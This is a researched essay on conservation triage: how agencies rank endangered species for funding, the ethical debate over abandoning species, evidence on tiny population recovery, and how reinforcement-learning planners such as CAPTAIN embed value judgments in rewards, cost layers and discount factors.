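American officials ranked species long before they had a triage tool. In 1983 the Fish and Wildlife Service, which looks after most species under the Endangered Species Act, began giving each a priority number based on factors such as degree of threat, taxonomic uniqueness and prospects of recovery. Iacona, Avery-Gomm and colleagues (2022), in *Hurdles to developing quantitative decision support for Endangered Species Act resource allocation*, write that the agency used these numbers mainly to decide the order of its work, not to divide its budget. Gilman cites a 2005 government audit among the evidence that office workload, instructions from Congress and the chance of attracting partners' money mattered more than the priority numbers.

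The resulting spending was very uneven. Between 1998 and 2012, about 5% of the listed species received more than 80% of the money, while 80% of them shared 5%. In 2016, nearly half of the $1.4 billion that the federal government spent went to ten species, seven of them fish. Federal agencies had no choice about some of this spending, because the law requires them to make up for harm from their own projects. For example, the agency that runs dams in the Pacific Northwest has to pay for salmon habitat.

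In other cases officials did have a choice. In the 1980s biologists did not know how to save the California condor or several Hawaiian forest birds. The government and its partners caught every remaining condor for captive breeding, and the population grew from 27 to more than 450. They did not try captive breeding for the Hawaiian birds, though no document ranked the condor above them, and several of the birds are now extinct or probably extinct.

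In *Conservation triage or injurious neglect in endangered species recovery* (2016), Leah Gerber, a biologist at Arizona State University, compared the budgets in recovery plans with what agencies spent. She estimated that 1,125 species needed $1.21 billion a year and were getting less than a quarter of it. She also found species that were not doing well even though they received more than their planned budgets. Gerber calls these species "costly yet futile", and The Wildlife Society's *Wildlife funding could better prioritize recovery* calls them "costly failures". Moving only the surplus from their plans to others would close the funding gap for more than 180 species.

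Gerber's analysis does not justify the word "futile." It compares spending with a recommended budget, whereas the protocol measures benefit as the difference between a species' prospects with and without a project. A bird that is declining slowly despite generous funding might already be extinct without it. The recommended budgets are also weak evidence. All About Birds' *Failing To Invest In Endangered Species Is A Tragedy Of The Commons* reports that more than 70% of recovery plans are over 20 years old, so some of the supposed surplus may reflect outdated plans.

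Between 2015 and 2018, Gerber and Michael Runge of the US Geological Survey led a group, including Maloney, Possingham and Brazill-Boast, that built a tool with the Fish and Wildlife Service. *Endangered species recovery* (Gerber, Runge and colleagues, 2018) presents a prototype, the Recovery Explorer. It adapts the New Zealand protocol to 1,315 species with recovery plans, and a manager can change the budget, the weights and the share that goes to each of the Service's eight regions.

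The most important setting is the goal. A manager who wants to prevent extinctions may get a list headed by species that are close to extinction and expensive to save, while one who wants as many species as possible to recover may get a list of more abundant species that cost less to help. *New data tool can help scientists use limited funds*, an article in The Conversation by members of the team, says the tool cannot determine which kinds of species people should save. The tool lets users compare the results of different answers.

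The magazine High Country News reported that, with 150 million dollars, choosing plans by cost-efficiency would recover more than 1,150 species, while choosing them at random would recover about 100. The agency doesn't choose at random, however, so this doesn't show how much better the tool would do than the agency's staff. The 150 million dollars also seems hard to reconcile with Gerber's 1.21 billion dollars a year for a similar number of species. One likely explanation is that a few very expensive plans account for most of Gerber's total, as the last 68 projects did in New South Wales.

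Staff of the Fish and Wildlife Service had doubts about the tool while the group was still working on it. Iacona and colleagues report that some feared people would see it as a "black box" that overrode local experts, who often know things missing from the data, such as a recent fire or an offer of help. Others thought the agency knew what to fund and lacked only the money. The group answered that the tool would compare options without prescribing one, and limited it to national decisions.

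They left out both money from other organizations and work the agency had already paid for. A nearly finished plan may therefore look as expensive as one nobody has started, and rank lower as a result. New South Wales similarly counted the full cost of each project, even if volunteers or grants were already covering part of it.

Gary Frazer, a senior official of the Fish and Wildlife Service, called the tool "potentially valuable" in *New Tool Helps Align Investment with Objectives in Biodiversity Conservation*, published by SESYNC, the research centre that supported the project. But Stuart Pimm, a conservation biologist at Duke University, feared that American politicians would use such a ranking to justify abandoning species. His concern is part of a wider moral dispute about triage.

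Noah Greenwald of the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, made a more practical objection, telling Gilman that the agency controlled too little money for any method of dividing it to make a difference. Its 2017 recovery budget was $84 million, much of it tied up in costs such as salaries, so the $150 million scenario assumed almost twice what the agency had. In 2022 Iacona and colleagues still called the tool a prototype.

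## Is it wrong to rank species for rescue?

Pimm made his case in "Against triage", a short article from 2000, long before the Recovery Explorer existed. The word "triage" comes from the French for sorting. Doctors on nineteenth-century battlefields sorted wounded soldiers and, when supplies ran short, let the worst injured die.

*Is conservation triage just smart decision making?* (Bottrill et al., 2008) began the present debate by defending triage as ordinary good management. Bottrill's coauthors included Joseph, Possingham, Pressey and Game. In 2009 the same journal published three letters in response, two critical and one supportive, along with a reply from Bottrill's group.

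### The exchange of 2008 and 2009

Bottrill and colleagues' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Conservation has too little money to do everything for every species.
2. Somebody therefore chooses which species get help, whether or not they admit it.
3. Weighing costs, benefits and chances of success achieves more than choosing in any other way.
4. So agencies should choose that way, and doing so is only efficient allocation.

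For an agency whose budget is fixed this year, the first two claims are hard to dispute. The third holds only if people agree on what counts as achieving more. The New Zealand trial produced a different list for each set of weights, and each list was efficient under the weights used to produce it.

Bottrill and colleagues also go too far in concluding that triage is an unavoidable step "rather than being an ethical position". Vucetich, Nelson and Bruskotter (2017), in *Conservation Triage Falls Short Because Conservation Is Not Like Emergency Medicine*, answer that any claim about what people should do is an ethical one if other beings bear the consequences. They are right, because a shortage of money forces someone to choose but doesn't make every way of choosing morally neutral.

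Talking Plants' *Can we keep all the pieces?* (2009) quotes the first hostile letter, by David Jachowski and Dylan Kesler. They did not object to spending money efficiently, but they concluded that models for dividing money should not include extinction as an acceptable outcome. Their argument rests on only two premises, that no species alive today should be allowed to go extinct, and that a triage model can leave a species with nothing and treat the result as acceptable.

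Suppose three species need 3, 4 and 5 million dollars and the agency has 8 million. A program that must save all three finds no solution. If the planner asks instead for the cheapest way to save them all, the program returns a total of 12 million, which is a useful figure to take to a finance minister. But the requirement to save every species doesn't help the agency decide how to spend its 8 million in the meantime.

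Bottrill and colleagues replied that triage "admits the possibility of extinction" but does not approve of it. This is a fair distinction, but some supporters did want to abandon species. ConservationBytes' *Classics* (2009), a blog post in favour of triage, called it senseless to "waste money on the doomed and ecologically redundant". According to Arizona State University's *On the topic of strategic prioritization, or ‘species triage’* (2017), which defends triage, funding one species pushes the unfunded ones closer to extinction, and opponents merely hide that a choice is being made.

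Parr and colleagues wrote the second hostile letter on behalf of the Alliance for Zero Extinction, a coalition that works to protect the last refuges of highly threatened species. They argued that such species are not necessarily impossible or expensive to save, and that political will could raise conservation funding enormously. They concluded that conservationists should protect those last sites by law and "might just save everything". Their example was the whooping crane, which a narrow version of triage might have abandoned, but which recovered from 15 birds to more than 500.

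The crane's recovery proves that a tiny population can rebound, but not that the money was well spent. In the Talking Plants post, the botanist wondered which other species went extinct while conservationists concentrated on the crane. The coalition's approach has gained ground since then, and the coalition now lists over 850 sites, more than half of them at least partly protected.

In the friendly letter, Dan Faith of the Australian Museum suggested that planners also try to keep the worst possible loss small. The usual formula maximizes the average result, so a planner who would accept a mediocre outcome to avoid risking a disaster might choose differently.

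In *Finite conservation funds mean triage is unavoidable* (2009), Bottrill's group answered that the critics had confused two questions. Triage can help decide how to spend the money that exists, but how much society should spend depends on values and politics. The group wrote that conservationists work on both questions but should keep them separate.

This reply works if the way conservationists divide the money doesn't affect how much they get. Most of the later debate is about whether it does.

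Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether the budget is fixed, whether public talk of triage shrinks it, and whether very small populations can recover. The evidence on these points is uneven.

### Is the budget fixed?

Vucetich and colleagues point out that the answer depends on who is choosing. A private donor or a charity has little money compared with the need and has to be selective. So does a government agency, because other people set its budget. But a nation's citizens can decide to spend more. For a nation, a shortage of money doesn't justify giving up on many species, because the shortage results from how little its citizens value them.

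Vucetich and colleagues say that a conservation agency has two duties, to spend its money well and to persuade the public that it needs more. They say the language of triage may help with the first duty while undermining the second.

Figures collected in *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage* (Wiedenfeld, Alberts and colleagues, 2021) support the point about nations. One estimate put the world's yearly conservation spending at 21.5 billion US dollars, and another put the need at 76.1 billion. The world could afford the larger sum, which is less than a thousandth of its economy, but it may not spend that much. Wiedenfeld and colleagues concede that even doubling the spending would be daunting.

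They also deny that one species' gain has to be another's loss. Campaigns for particular animals bring in donors who would not otherwise have given, and protecting a site for one species helps others that live there. China's 67 giant panda reserves provide benefits worth 10 to 27 times what they cost to maintain. But most of those benefits, such as clean water, don't give the agency money to spend on other species.

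Triage also assumes that planners can move money between species. In Discover's *Should Conservationists Allow Some Species to Die Out*, Possingham says that the budget needed to save the North Island brown kiwi could protect six other threatened species in New Zealand. That comparison is useful to a government that can spend the money on either, but it doesn't apply to a company that will sponsor only a kiwi. Open Education Alberta, a Canadian textbook, notes that conservation money generally can't be moved around the way bandages can. American dam operators' spending on salmon is a good example.

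An agency dividing this year's grant has a nearly fixed budget, while a government planning the next twenty years has a much less fixed one, so triage is a better guide for the agency. What conservation makes people give up can also change over twenty years. *Triage in Conservation* (Hayward and Castley, 2018) reports a warning from Woodcock and Hayward that such changes can overturn the calculations behind an old plan.

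### Does talk of triage reduce the money?

*Triage Approaches Send Adverse Political Signals for Conservation* (Buckley, 2016) treats conservation as a political game between advocates and opponents. Buckley argues that the public now sees every extinction as a regrettable failure, which makes projects that threaten a species difficult and expensive. Once a respected conservationist endorses triage, opponents can say that conservationists themselves accept extinctions, so one more should not matter. Buckley concludes that this political damage far outweighs any gain from spending the existing money better.

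The mechanism is plausible, but Buckley has no budget figures to show that it works this way. Opponents also did not need conservationists to give them the idea of accepting extinctions. In consultations on sustainable development that Buckley wrote about in 1991, long before the 2008 article, a mining industry representative suggested that a tenth of Australia's species could go extinct in the interests of mineral production. Opponents might, however, find it easier to say such things in public now.

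If ranking species lets each dollar achieve 50% more, and results are proportional to spending, an agency is better off ranking unless the agency loses more than a third of its budget as a result. If ranking triples what a dollar achieves, the agency could lose up to two thirds without being worse off. Nobody in the debate has estimated how large the budget cut would be.

Supporters think that ranking species may instead help raise money. Wilson, Morales and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Prioritisation to prevent extinction* that a ranking can show what each level of funding would achieve, so that campaigners can raise money to fill the gap. Managers in New South Wales did use their costed plans to ask for money, but this is a single case, and the state might have found the money anyway. A fair test would compare agencies that adopted triage with similar ones that didn't, and neither side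 offers one.

Vucetich and colleagues describe two cases in which they think officials cited efficiency to hide other motives. In one, the US Fish and Wildlife Service shifted effort away from wild red wolves in 2016, citing efficient use of its resources, but published no analysis of the alternatives. Vucetich and colleagues suspect the real reason was opposition from landowners and state governments.

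Their other case is the woodland caribou of Alberta, Canada. A triage study estimated that protecting the animals' habitat from oil and forestry companies would cost more than 100 billion dollars in lost opportunities, while killing wolves would cost tens of millions. Alberta cited this study in its decisions to rely on wolf control and a fenced herd, though most people familiar with the caribou believe they need the habitat.

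Optimization also produced an argument for protecting that habitat. *Selection of Reserves for Woodland Caribou Using an Optimization Approach* found that protecting only the range of the fastest-declining herd would cost 8.2 times as much as a set of well-chosen reserves with a 60% protection target. Putting the weakest herds first therefore protected little and made protection look far too expensive. The same kind of calculation can support either side, depending on who uses it and which options they include. In a post about the caribou, UBC Zoology (2017) calls such decisions policy rather than science.

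### Can tiny populations recover?

Some supporters of triage thought that certain species were beyond help. In 1974 only four Mauritius kestrels remained in the wild. Five years later, the British environmentalist Norman Myers suggested that conservationists might abandon the species to its "all-but inevitable fate" and spend the money on birds with better prospects. Conservationists controlled predators, put up nest boxes and bred kestrels in captivity, and by the late 1990s there were 350 to 500, although the number had dropped below 250 by 2021.

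Wiedenfeld and colleagues collected similar cases. The giant tortoise of Española, in the Galápagos, went from 15 animals in 1974 to more than 1,500. The Lord Howe Island stick insect, rediscovered in 2001 with 24 individuals, has a captive population of over 14,500. A tree species from the island of Rodrigues was down to a single plant and now numbers in the hundreds. Because the list includes only successes, it shows that recovery is possible but not how common it is.

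*Inevitable fates?* (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026) also looked at the failures. The researchers identified every bird and mammal species known to have had fewer than 50 individuals in the wild at some point since 1950, and could judge the outcome for 141 of them. They counted a species as having received direct action if people had tackled the causes of its decline, for instance by removing rats, or had managed the animals themselves, as in captive breeding. Laws and publicity alone did not count.

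| Outcome | Direct action (51 species) | No direct action (90 species) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached at least 100 individuals | 31 (61%) | 2 (2%) |
| Still below 100 | 14 (27%) | 55 (61%) |
| Extinct | 6 (12%) | 33 (37%) |

The 31 recoveries took a median of 18 years from the first direct action. The evidence that action prevents extinction is weaker than the evidence that it leads to recovery. After allowing for differences such as how fast a species breeds, Smith and colleagues could not rule out, for each type of action, that it had no effect on extinction.

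Conservationists did not choose these species at random, and they may have picked those that were easier to help. Removing rats from an island is a proven technique, while nobody has a good remedy for the malaria that kills Hawaiian forest birds. Smith and colleagues found no sign that the type of threat decided which species got help, but they still consider this bias plausible. Some species in the second column may also have been more numerous than the records suggest. When the team randomly removed up to half of the doubtful cases, the link between action and recovery remained.

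Smith and colleagues' findings are strong evidence against giving up on a bird or mammal species because few are left, but weaker evidence against triage as governments practised it. New South Wales already assumed that nearly every species in its ranking would probably survive with a full project, and cost largely decided the order. Smith and colleagues did not compare costs, and saving a kestrel species may cost as much as saving ten plant species, even if all of them can recover.

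Triage also seems to have caused few extinctions so far. Smith and colleagues found little explicit evidence of people deliberately withholding help from a species that then died out, except for the baiji, a Yangtze river dolphin. Officials knew for more than a decade that the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat, was declining, but they put off acting until it disappeared, and a ranking with a deadline might have helped it.

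However, refusals may not be put in writing. Several of Wiedenfeld's co-authors say donors and officials have told them privately that they won't fund the vaquita, a Mexican porpoise, or the Sumatran rhinoceros, because these species can't recover.

The recoveries do not show that zero extinction is achievable everywhere. ConservationBytes' *Fallacy of zero-extinction targets* (2022) argues that extinctions happen without people, that past habitat loss has already made more of them certain, and that climate change will add to the number. The first point does not apply to the goal of Wiedenfeld and colleagues, which is to prevent extinctions that humans cause. The other two are more serious, though the kestrel's recovery is a reason for caution about calling any extinction certain. *Conservation should not make 'perfect' an enemy of 'good'* (Cannon and Lerdau, 2023) extends the argument to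 plants, objecting to a proposal to stop every plant extinction that technology can prevent.

### The comparison with medicine

Vucetich and colleagues ask readers to picture two paramedics who reach an accident with dozens of injured people. For a short time, the paramedics have only the supplies on hand, and everyone agrees that each patient's life matters. Conservation differs on both points. A species usually declines over years, which gives people time to raise more money, and people disagree about how much a wolf or a beetle matters. The triage formula represents a species' value as a weight, so people who disagree about that value would choose different weights. Vucetich and colleagues think the hardest task in conservation is to persuade people to value species more, which a formula can't do.

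Wilson and Law (2016), in *Ethics of Conservation Triage*, think the comparison with medical triage can still be useful if conservationists draw on the right part of medicine. Hospital emergency departments treat the most urgent patients first and turn nobody away. Doctors withhold treatment from the worst cases mainly in disasters and pandemics, and even then uneasily. Conservation triage resembles disaster triage, so its supporters can't rely on the public's trust in emergency rooms to justify it.

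Doctors also know far more about their patients than conservationists know about species. Ten bog turtles, which live a long time, may have much better prospects than ten pygmy rabbits, so a rule based only on population size would misjudge one of them. Hospitals provide prevention and care for the dying alongside triage, while conservation programs often treat the ranking as the whole system.

*Conservation Hospice* (2020) extends the idea of care for the dying to species, proposing that even those with little hope should get some care, preferably in their own habitat. One reason is respect, and another is that a remedy may be found later. Drowning in fishing nets cut the vaquita population from about 150 to fewer than 20 in 15 years, and a little money now could keep the species alive until somebody solves that problem. The essay also argues that money taken from doomed species is unlikely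 to go to the cheapest rescues, because the public will keep demanding help for tigers and polar bears whatever a formula recommends.

The proposal makes the choice less harsh but doesn't remove it, because an agency still has to decide how much to spend on care, and that money could have gone to a rescue. Guaranteeing a small amount for each species would at least make visible the cost of abandoning none of them.

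The case for ranking species does not depend on the comparison to medical triage. Vucetich and colleagues, who object to the assumptions that the word "triage" implies, still call clear goals and careful spending indisputably valuable to any organization.

### What should the ranking maximize?

Kerrie Wilson co-wrote the 2008 article, but by 2016 she and Law thought the debate had treated the ethics superficially. They argued that decision theory, the study of how to choose well among options, can identify the best option once somebody has set a goal, but doesn't determine what to maximize, for whom or how. Different goals produce different rankings, some of which would put the most endangered species first. So calling triage rational doesn't settle whether a particular ranking is right.

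An invented case shows how much the goal matters. An agency has 5 million dollars. It can spend all of it on a species of rail, a ground-living bird, that has 12 individuals left, and raise its chance of survival from 5% to 65%. Or it can spend 1 million on each of five rare plant species and raise each one's chance from 60% to 90%.

| Plan | Expected number of survivors, out of six | Chance that all six survive |
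|---|---|---|
| Fund the rail | 3.65 | 5% |
| Fund the plants | 4.55 | 3% |

Under the usual formula, an agency would fund the plants. If it wanted the best chance of no extinctions, it would fund the rail, although it would probably lose at least one species either way. Each choice is rational for its goal, and more data on rails or plants would not show which goal is better.

Wilson and Law describe three principles that medical triage has to balance. Utility means doing the most good overall, which here favours the plants if every species counts equally. Need means helping the worst off first, which favours the rail. Equality means giving everyone the same opportunity for care, and an agency could apply it by tossing a coin between the two plans. Many conservationists lean towards need. CHANS Lab Views (2011) describes a survey in which a strong majority of conservation scientists thought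 the most vulnerable species should have the highest priority.

The main schools of ethics also judge the agency's ranking differently. *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation* (Latombe, Arbieu and colleagues, 2025) defines a consequentialist as someone who judges an action by its results. A consequentialist who counts species would fund the plants, while one who gives the rail more than 2.5 times a plant's weight would fund the rail. One who counts animal suffering might ignore the plants. If Buckley is right about the political damage, a consequentialist could accept the ranking but oppose publishing it.

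On a rights-based view, whether the ranking is wrong depends on who has rights and what those rights are. If each species has a right to some help, a plan that gives the rail nothing is wrong however well the plants do, and the agency should guarantee every species a minimum. If each species has only a right not to be destroyed, the ranking doesn't violate it, but a permit to drain the rail's marsh would. People who give rights to individual animals instead of species may object to the rail project itself if it involves killing the rats that eat the eggs.

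A duty-based view starts from what people owe. Its central claim is the title of Cafaro and Primack's 2014 paper, *Species Extinction is a Great Moral Wrong*. Many duty-based thinkers, though, judge causing an extinction more harshly than failing to prevent one. A traditional principle, which Latombe and colleagues call double effect, permits an action with a harmful side effect if the person neither intends the harm nor uses it as a means. Funding the plants seems to pass this test, because the plants benefit from the money and not from the rail's death. The principle is harder to satisfy if the government drained the marsh, since it then owes the rail a repair that it doesn't owe the plants. The usual formula has no term for who caused the decline.

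Vucetich and colleagues also argue that an agency which can't afford to meet an obligation still has it, just as the United States would not legalize murder because about a third of cases go unsolved. They worry about rankings that affect a species' legal status as well as its funding. Listing under the Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to kill an animal or degrade its habitat, even if there is no money for a recovery project. By 2011 the Fish and Wildlife Service had found that 251 species deserved protection under the Act but had left them off the list because others had priority. Those species went without legal protection as well as a place in the queue for money, and the agency promised a final decision on each of them only after a court settlement.

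## What changes when the tool learns its own policy?

Triage formulas and reserve-selection programs follow rules that people wrote down. Some newer programs learn their own rule for choosing places, called a policy, by trial and error in a simulated world. Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning. People still define the reward, the score that the program learns to maximize.

*Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) introduced CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial Intelligence), the first such program for choosing protected areas. Daniele Silvestro, a biologist, compared it to a video game in an interview with The Conversation. The player places protected areas in an artificial world, earns a reward for each species that survives to the end, and has to play many times to become good.

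### How CAPTAIN learns

1. The simulation fills a grid with individuals of many species, which die, spread and replace one another while human disturbance grows and the climate warms.
2. The program receives a summary of each block of cells that it could protect. The summary includes the number of species that no protected block contains yet, the number of rare species, and the block's cost relative to the remaining budget.
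3. A neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers, turns the summary into a probability for each block, and the program picks one.
4. Protection cuts human disturbance in that block to a low level at once, though the climate goes on warming there.
5. The reward is the total value of the species that survive the run.
6. Training repeats the run with many slightly altered copies of the network, then shifts the network's numbers towards the copies that earned the most.

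Once the network is trained, planners can give it real maps. In one simulated test, the ten blocks it chose out of 100 held 447 species, more than any of 10,000 random sets of ten. The network had not simply picked the richest blocks, and Silvestro and colleagues conclude that it had learned complementarity. But the designers had supplied much of that idea by counting only the species that still lacked protection.

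The simulated world has assumptions built in too. Every park in it works from the day it opens, so the network never learns what to do about a park whose rules nobody enforces. A trained network is also much harder to interpret than Kirkpatrick's list of scores for Tasmanian plants, which counted an endangered species as three ordinary ones. No single number in CAPTAIN's network has a meaning like that.

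### What the reward decides

Silvestro and colleagues trained CAPTAIN with three different rewards and tested each version on 250 simulated worlds. They compared the results with a policy that spent the same budget on random blocks:

| What the reward counted | Average result compared with random choice |
|---|---|
| Species that survive, all with equal value | 26% more species protected |
| Commercial value of surviving species, such as timber price | 10.9% fewer species lost |
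| Area protected | 27.6% more cells protected, but 13.6% more species lost |

The version trained on area bought the cheapest cells, whatever lived there. Its effect on extinctions varied so much between worlds that the researchers could not statistically distinguish it from random choice, so the 13.6% is a rough figure. Even so, protecting over a quarter more land with no detectable benefit to species over random choice is a poor result. Silvestro and colleagues warn that area targets could encourage governments to protect land that nobody wants to use, as Pressey complained they had done with twentieth-century reserves.

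They also tested how much information the program needs. The 26% came from complete surveys at every step. Repeated surveys with the errors typical of volunteers gave 24.9%, and a single complete survey at the start gave 20%. CAPTAIN's main addition to older tools is that it chooses places over time, using updated information.

Later projects have applied the method to other goals. *Using artificial intelligence to optimize ecological restoration for climate and biodiversity* starts from the fact that the priority areas for storing carbon differ from those for saving threatened species. *Future-proofing agrobiodiversity* is about species whose ranges shift as the climate warms, and about distinct populations within a species. Each goal needs its own reward, which requires a decision about what to count.

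A reward can also contain a price list. Yao (2026), in *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, trained a program to rearrange land use in a 25-kilometre square on the lake's western shore. Most of the reward came from an estimate of what each type of land provides, in dollars per hectare per year:

| Type of land | Value |
|---|---|
| Crops | 332 |
| Built-up area | 295 |
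| Trees | 238 |
| Rangeland | 184 |
| Bare ground | 0 |

By these values alone, replacing a hectare of trees with buildings raises the score by 57. Yao also rewarded large unbroken blocks, with a weight of 4 for crops, 2 for buildings and 1 for trees, and added a separate bonus for trees beside water. The trained program expanded cropland while reducing bare ground and rangeland. The reward has no term for any herders who graze that rangeland.

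The value for crops includes a 35% increase for regenerative farming, which Yao openly calls the "headline policy setting". Without it, crops would be worth 246 and built-up land would have the highest value. An apparent safeguard would end a run if the landscape's release of water vapour fell too far, but Yao set the permitted fall at 100%, so it can never take effect.

The trained policy also failed to maximize its own reward. On the test maps, it raised the score by 8.50 on average, compared with 12.95 for a simple rule that always made the best next change. The trained policy left some crops or buildings beside the water, while the simple rule left none. A reader who checked only the reward would expect fewer of them there than the policy left.

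### When a cost stands in for something else

Silvestro and colleagues trained the network only on simulated worlds, then tested it on real data: maps of 1,517 tree species that grow only in Madagascar, on a grid of 22,394 squares of 5 by 5 kilometres. They asked for a plan that covered at least 10% of each species' potential range. The budget would buy at most 10% of the squares, and fewer if the plan included expensive ones.

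Following an earlier study, they made each square's cost proportional to human disturbance. They also assumed that disturbance drives out sensitive trees. Nobody had measured how sensitive each species was, so they drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each and repeated the draw 50 times. A tree with a sensitivity of 0.5, for example, had a 60% chance of being present in a square with a disturbance of 0.8. Disturbance therefore counted against a square twice, by raising its cost and by reducing the number of species it seemed to hold.

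Basing the cost layer on disturbance is a sensible way to find surviving forest, but it also assigns a low cost to forest where people gather food and leave few traces.

CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68% of the 50 versions of the data, while Marxan did so in at most 2%. CAPTAIN's plans also covered a median of 22% of each species' range, compared with 14% for Marxan. In the simulated worlds, CAPTAIN lost fewer species than Marxan in 64% of cases when both chose every site at once, and in 77% when both chose one site at a time.

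The comparison in the simulated worlds favours CAPTAIN somewhat, because its reward was the number of surviving species, while Marxan was built to meet targets. In Madagascar both had the same targets, so CAPTAIN's advantage there is more impressive. But wherever CAPTAIN met every target, a plan that did so within budget must have existed, and an exact method like prioritizr's would have found one given enough time. The test therefore shows a weakness in Marxan's search more than a need for learning.

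An American health program shows the harm that can come from using cost as a stand-in for medical need. Health systems used the program to choose patients for extra care, and it ranked them by their predicted medical costs. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared those predictions with how ill the patients were. Their data covered 49,618 people at one academic hospital, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program ranked Black patients lower. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

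The program predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out, so a test of its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. That study tested a way to catch such errors early. Using records from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, the researchers could tell whether predicting total costs, avoidable costs or active chronic illnesses would produce the least bias. Obermeyer's team worked with the program's developer on a remedy, and Obermeyer told Scientific American in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that developers should run basic audits before a product reaches any patient.

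Predicting illness directly, instead of using cost as a stand-in, still leaves the choice between helping the sickest first and helping those who would benefit most, which conservationists will recognize from triage. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* followed patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. Ranking them by how much they would benefit from help led to fewer emergency and hospital visits than ranking them by risk. The benefit ranking tended to pick people with a new diagnosis or a refused insurance claim, while the risk ranking picked people with several long-standing illnesses. Someone who thinks the sickest should come first could accept this evidence and still prefer the risk ranking.

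In both health care and conservation, a low cost can be a sign of poverty. Low spending moved sick Black patients down the list for help, and in the global restoration map, low farm profits move poor farmers' land up the list for conversion. The problem is harder to check for in conservation. Obermeyer's team could compare costs with medical records, but conservation planners seldom have any record of what residents would lose.

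### How the training method picks places

Weights, cost layers and omissions could already hide value judgments, and a reward is an objective function under another name. Training can now hide them too. *Beyond Expected Value*, a preprint by Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026), shows how much training can matter. The team trained CAPTAIN in several ways, using maps of 583 marine species around New Zealand and a budget of 17,000 grid cells.

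Evolution strategies, the original method, judges each run only by its final score. A newer method, proximal policy optimization, gives credit to individual steps. It relies on a critic, a second network that predicts how well the rest of the run will go. An ordinary critic predicts the average outcome, while a distributional critic predicts the whole range of outcomes. The critic guides the training but does not choose any cells itself. The table gives the number of species that the simulation placed in each Red List category at the end:

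| Training | Least Concern | Near Threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 395 | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 |
| Evolution strategies | 545 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Newer method, ordinary critic | 530 | 38 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Newer method, distributional critic | 540 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The three trained versions protect species about equally well, but the distributional critic's plan differed from each of the other two by 48%. If that is the share of cells in one plan that the other lacks, the difference is about 8,200 cells. Quintero Ossa and colleagues think the three plans match on the habitat of the most endangered species and differ on the larger areas that matter to Near Threatened and Vulnerable species.

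A fisher who asks why the plan closes one bay but not the next might therefore get an answer about the critic. Pressey found in 1997 that the choice of selection rule and the way of breaking ties similarly decided between sites. Anyone could read those rules, but reading a description of a critic won't show why the plan closes a particular bay.

Quintero Ossa and colleagues trained each version only once and call the comparisons indicative. Two runs of the same method might produce quite different plans, and chance would then have decided between some of the places. Repeating the training would show whether this happens, but a full run took between 19 and 58 hours on the team's computer. At that speed, trying ten alternative weights could take from 8 to 24 days, far longer than a Marxan user needs to test ten settings.

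A change made for technical reasons can also alter the goal. CAPTAIN's original reward included a penalty for cost, which made the newer method learn badly. Quintero Ossa and colleagues replaced that reward with one that compares the ecological value of the chosen cells with the average value of those still available, and used a separate rule to limit the plan to 17,000 cells. As they describe it, avoiding an expensive cell no longer increases the reward.

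Quintero Ossa and colleagues also tried training on only the worst quarter of the simulated runs, to make the policy more cautious. Compared with the distributional critic alone, this left 20 species Near Threatened instead of 28 and 8 Vulnerable instead of 10, but 2 Endangered instead of none. They report no improvement, and explain that the simulated disturbances were too mild to make even the worst quarter of runs bad. Whether the cautious version did better depends on how the threat categories are weighted. If each step towards extinction counts equally, as in the Red List Index, it did better, with a total threat score of 62 instead of 68. By the IUCN's 50-year extinction probabilities it did worse, with about 6.2 expected extinctions instead of 5.5.

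### A discount rate without a calendar

The newer method also needs a discount factor, a number just below 1 by which the program multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Quintero Ossa and colleagues set it at 0.99. A run has 340 steps, so a reward at the last step counts for about 3% as much as the same reward at the first. With a factor of 0.999, it would count for 71%.

The preprint lists a discount factor of 0.99 among the training settings and gives no reason for it. The 2022 version of CAPTAIN added up the rewards from all steps without discounting, so the new training method introduced a preference for early results. Engineers usually treat the discount factor as a way to stabilize training, but here it also sets the weight given to later protection.

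Nobody can tell how strong the preference is, because the steps have no calendar length. Quintero Ossa and colleagues acknowledge this gap and want later users to close it. The same 0.99 could mean any of the following:

| If one step lasts | The run lasts | The yearly discount rate is |
|---|---|---|
| A week | 6.5 years | 69% |
| A month | 28 years | 13% |
| A year | 340 years | 1% |

A finance ministry would find a discount rate of 1% cautious and one of 69% absurd. A careful reviewer of any other long-term plan would ask about the discount rate, but an official who asked about it here could not get an answer.

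### Learning from people's answers

CAPTAIN's developers have proposed letting residents change the reward. In *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues adapt a method that AI companies use to train chatbots. CAPTAIN would first draw up a plan from data on species and costs. Residents would respond to it, the program would convert their responses into a second reward, and training would continue with both:

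*total reward = biological reward + α × local satisfaction*

The scale factor α sets the weight of residents' preferences relative to species. Suppose one plan earns 40 points for species and 2 for local satisfaction, and another earns 34 and 5. The program ranks the second plan higher once α exceeds 2. Silvestro and colleagues suggest trying a range of values to show the trade-off, but they do not say who should choose the final value.

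Converting the responses into scores involves further judgments. Residents could compare pairs of plans, and a statistical model would score each plan by how often people prefer it. The answer of someone who would lose a farm would then count the same as that of someone who mildly prefers the view. Residents could also mark hunting grounds or sacred sites on a map, and the program would blur the marks into a smooth layer of penalties. This would include places missing from the cost layers. But a penalty is weaker than locking a site out of the plan, because the program could still select the site if it had enough rare species.

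People's answers also depend on what they will get in return. Silvestro and colleagues note that communities may want a share of tourism income, better security or stronger property rights. People could therefore score the same map higher after an offer of compensation than before it.

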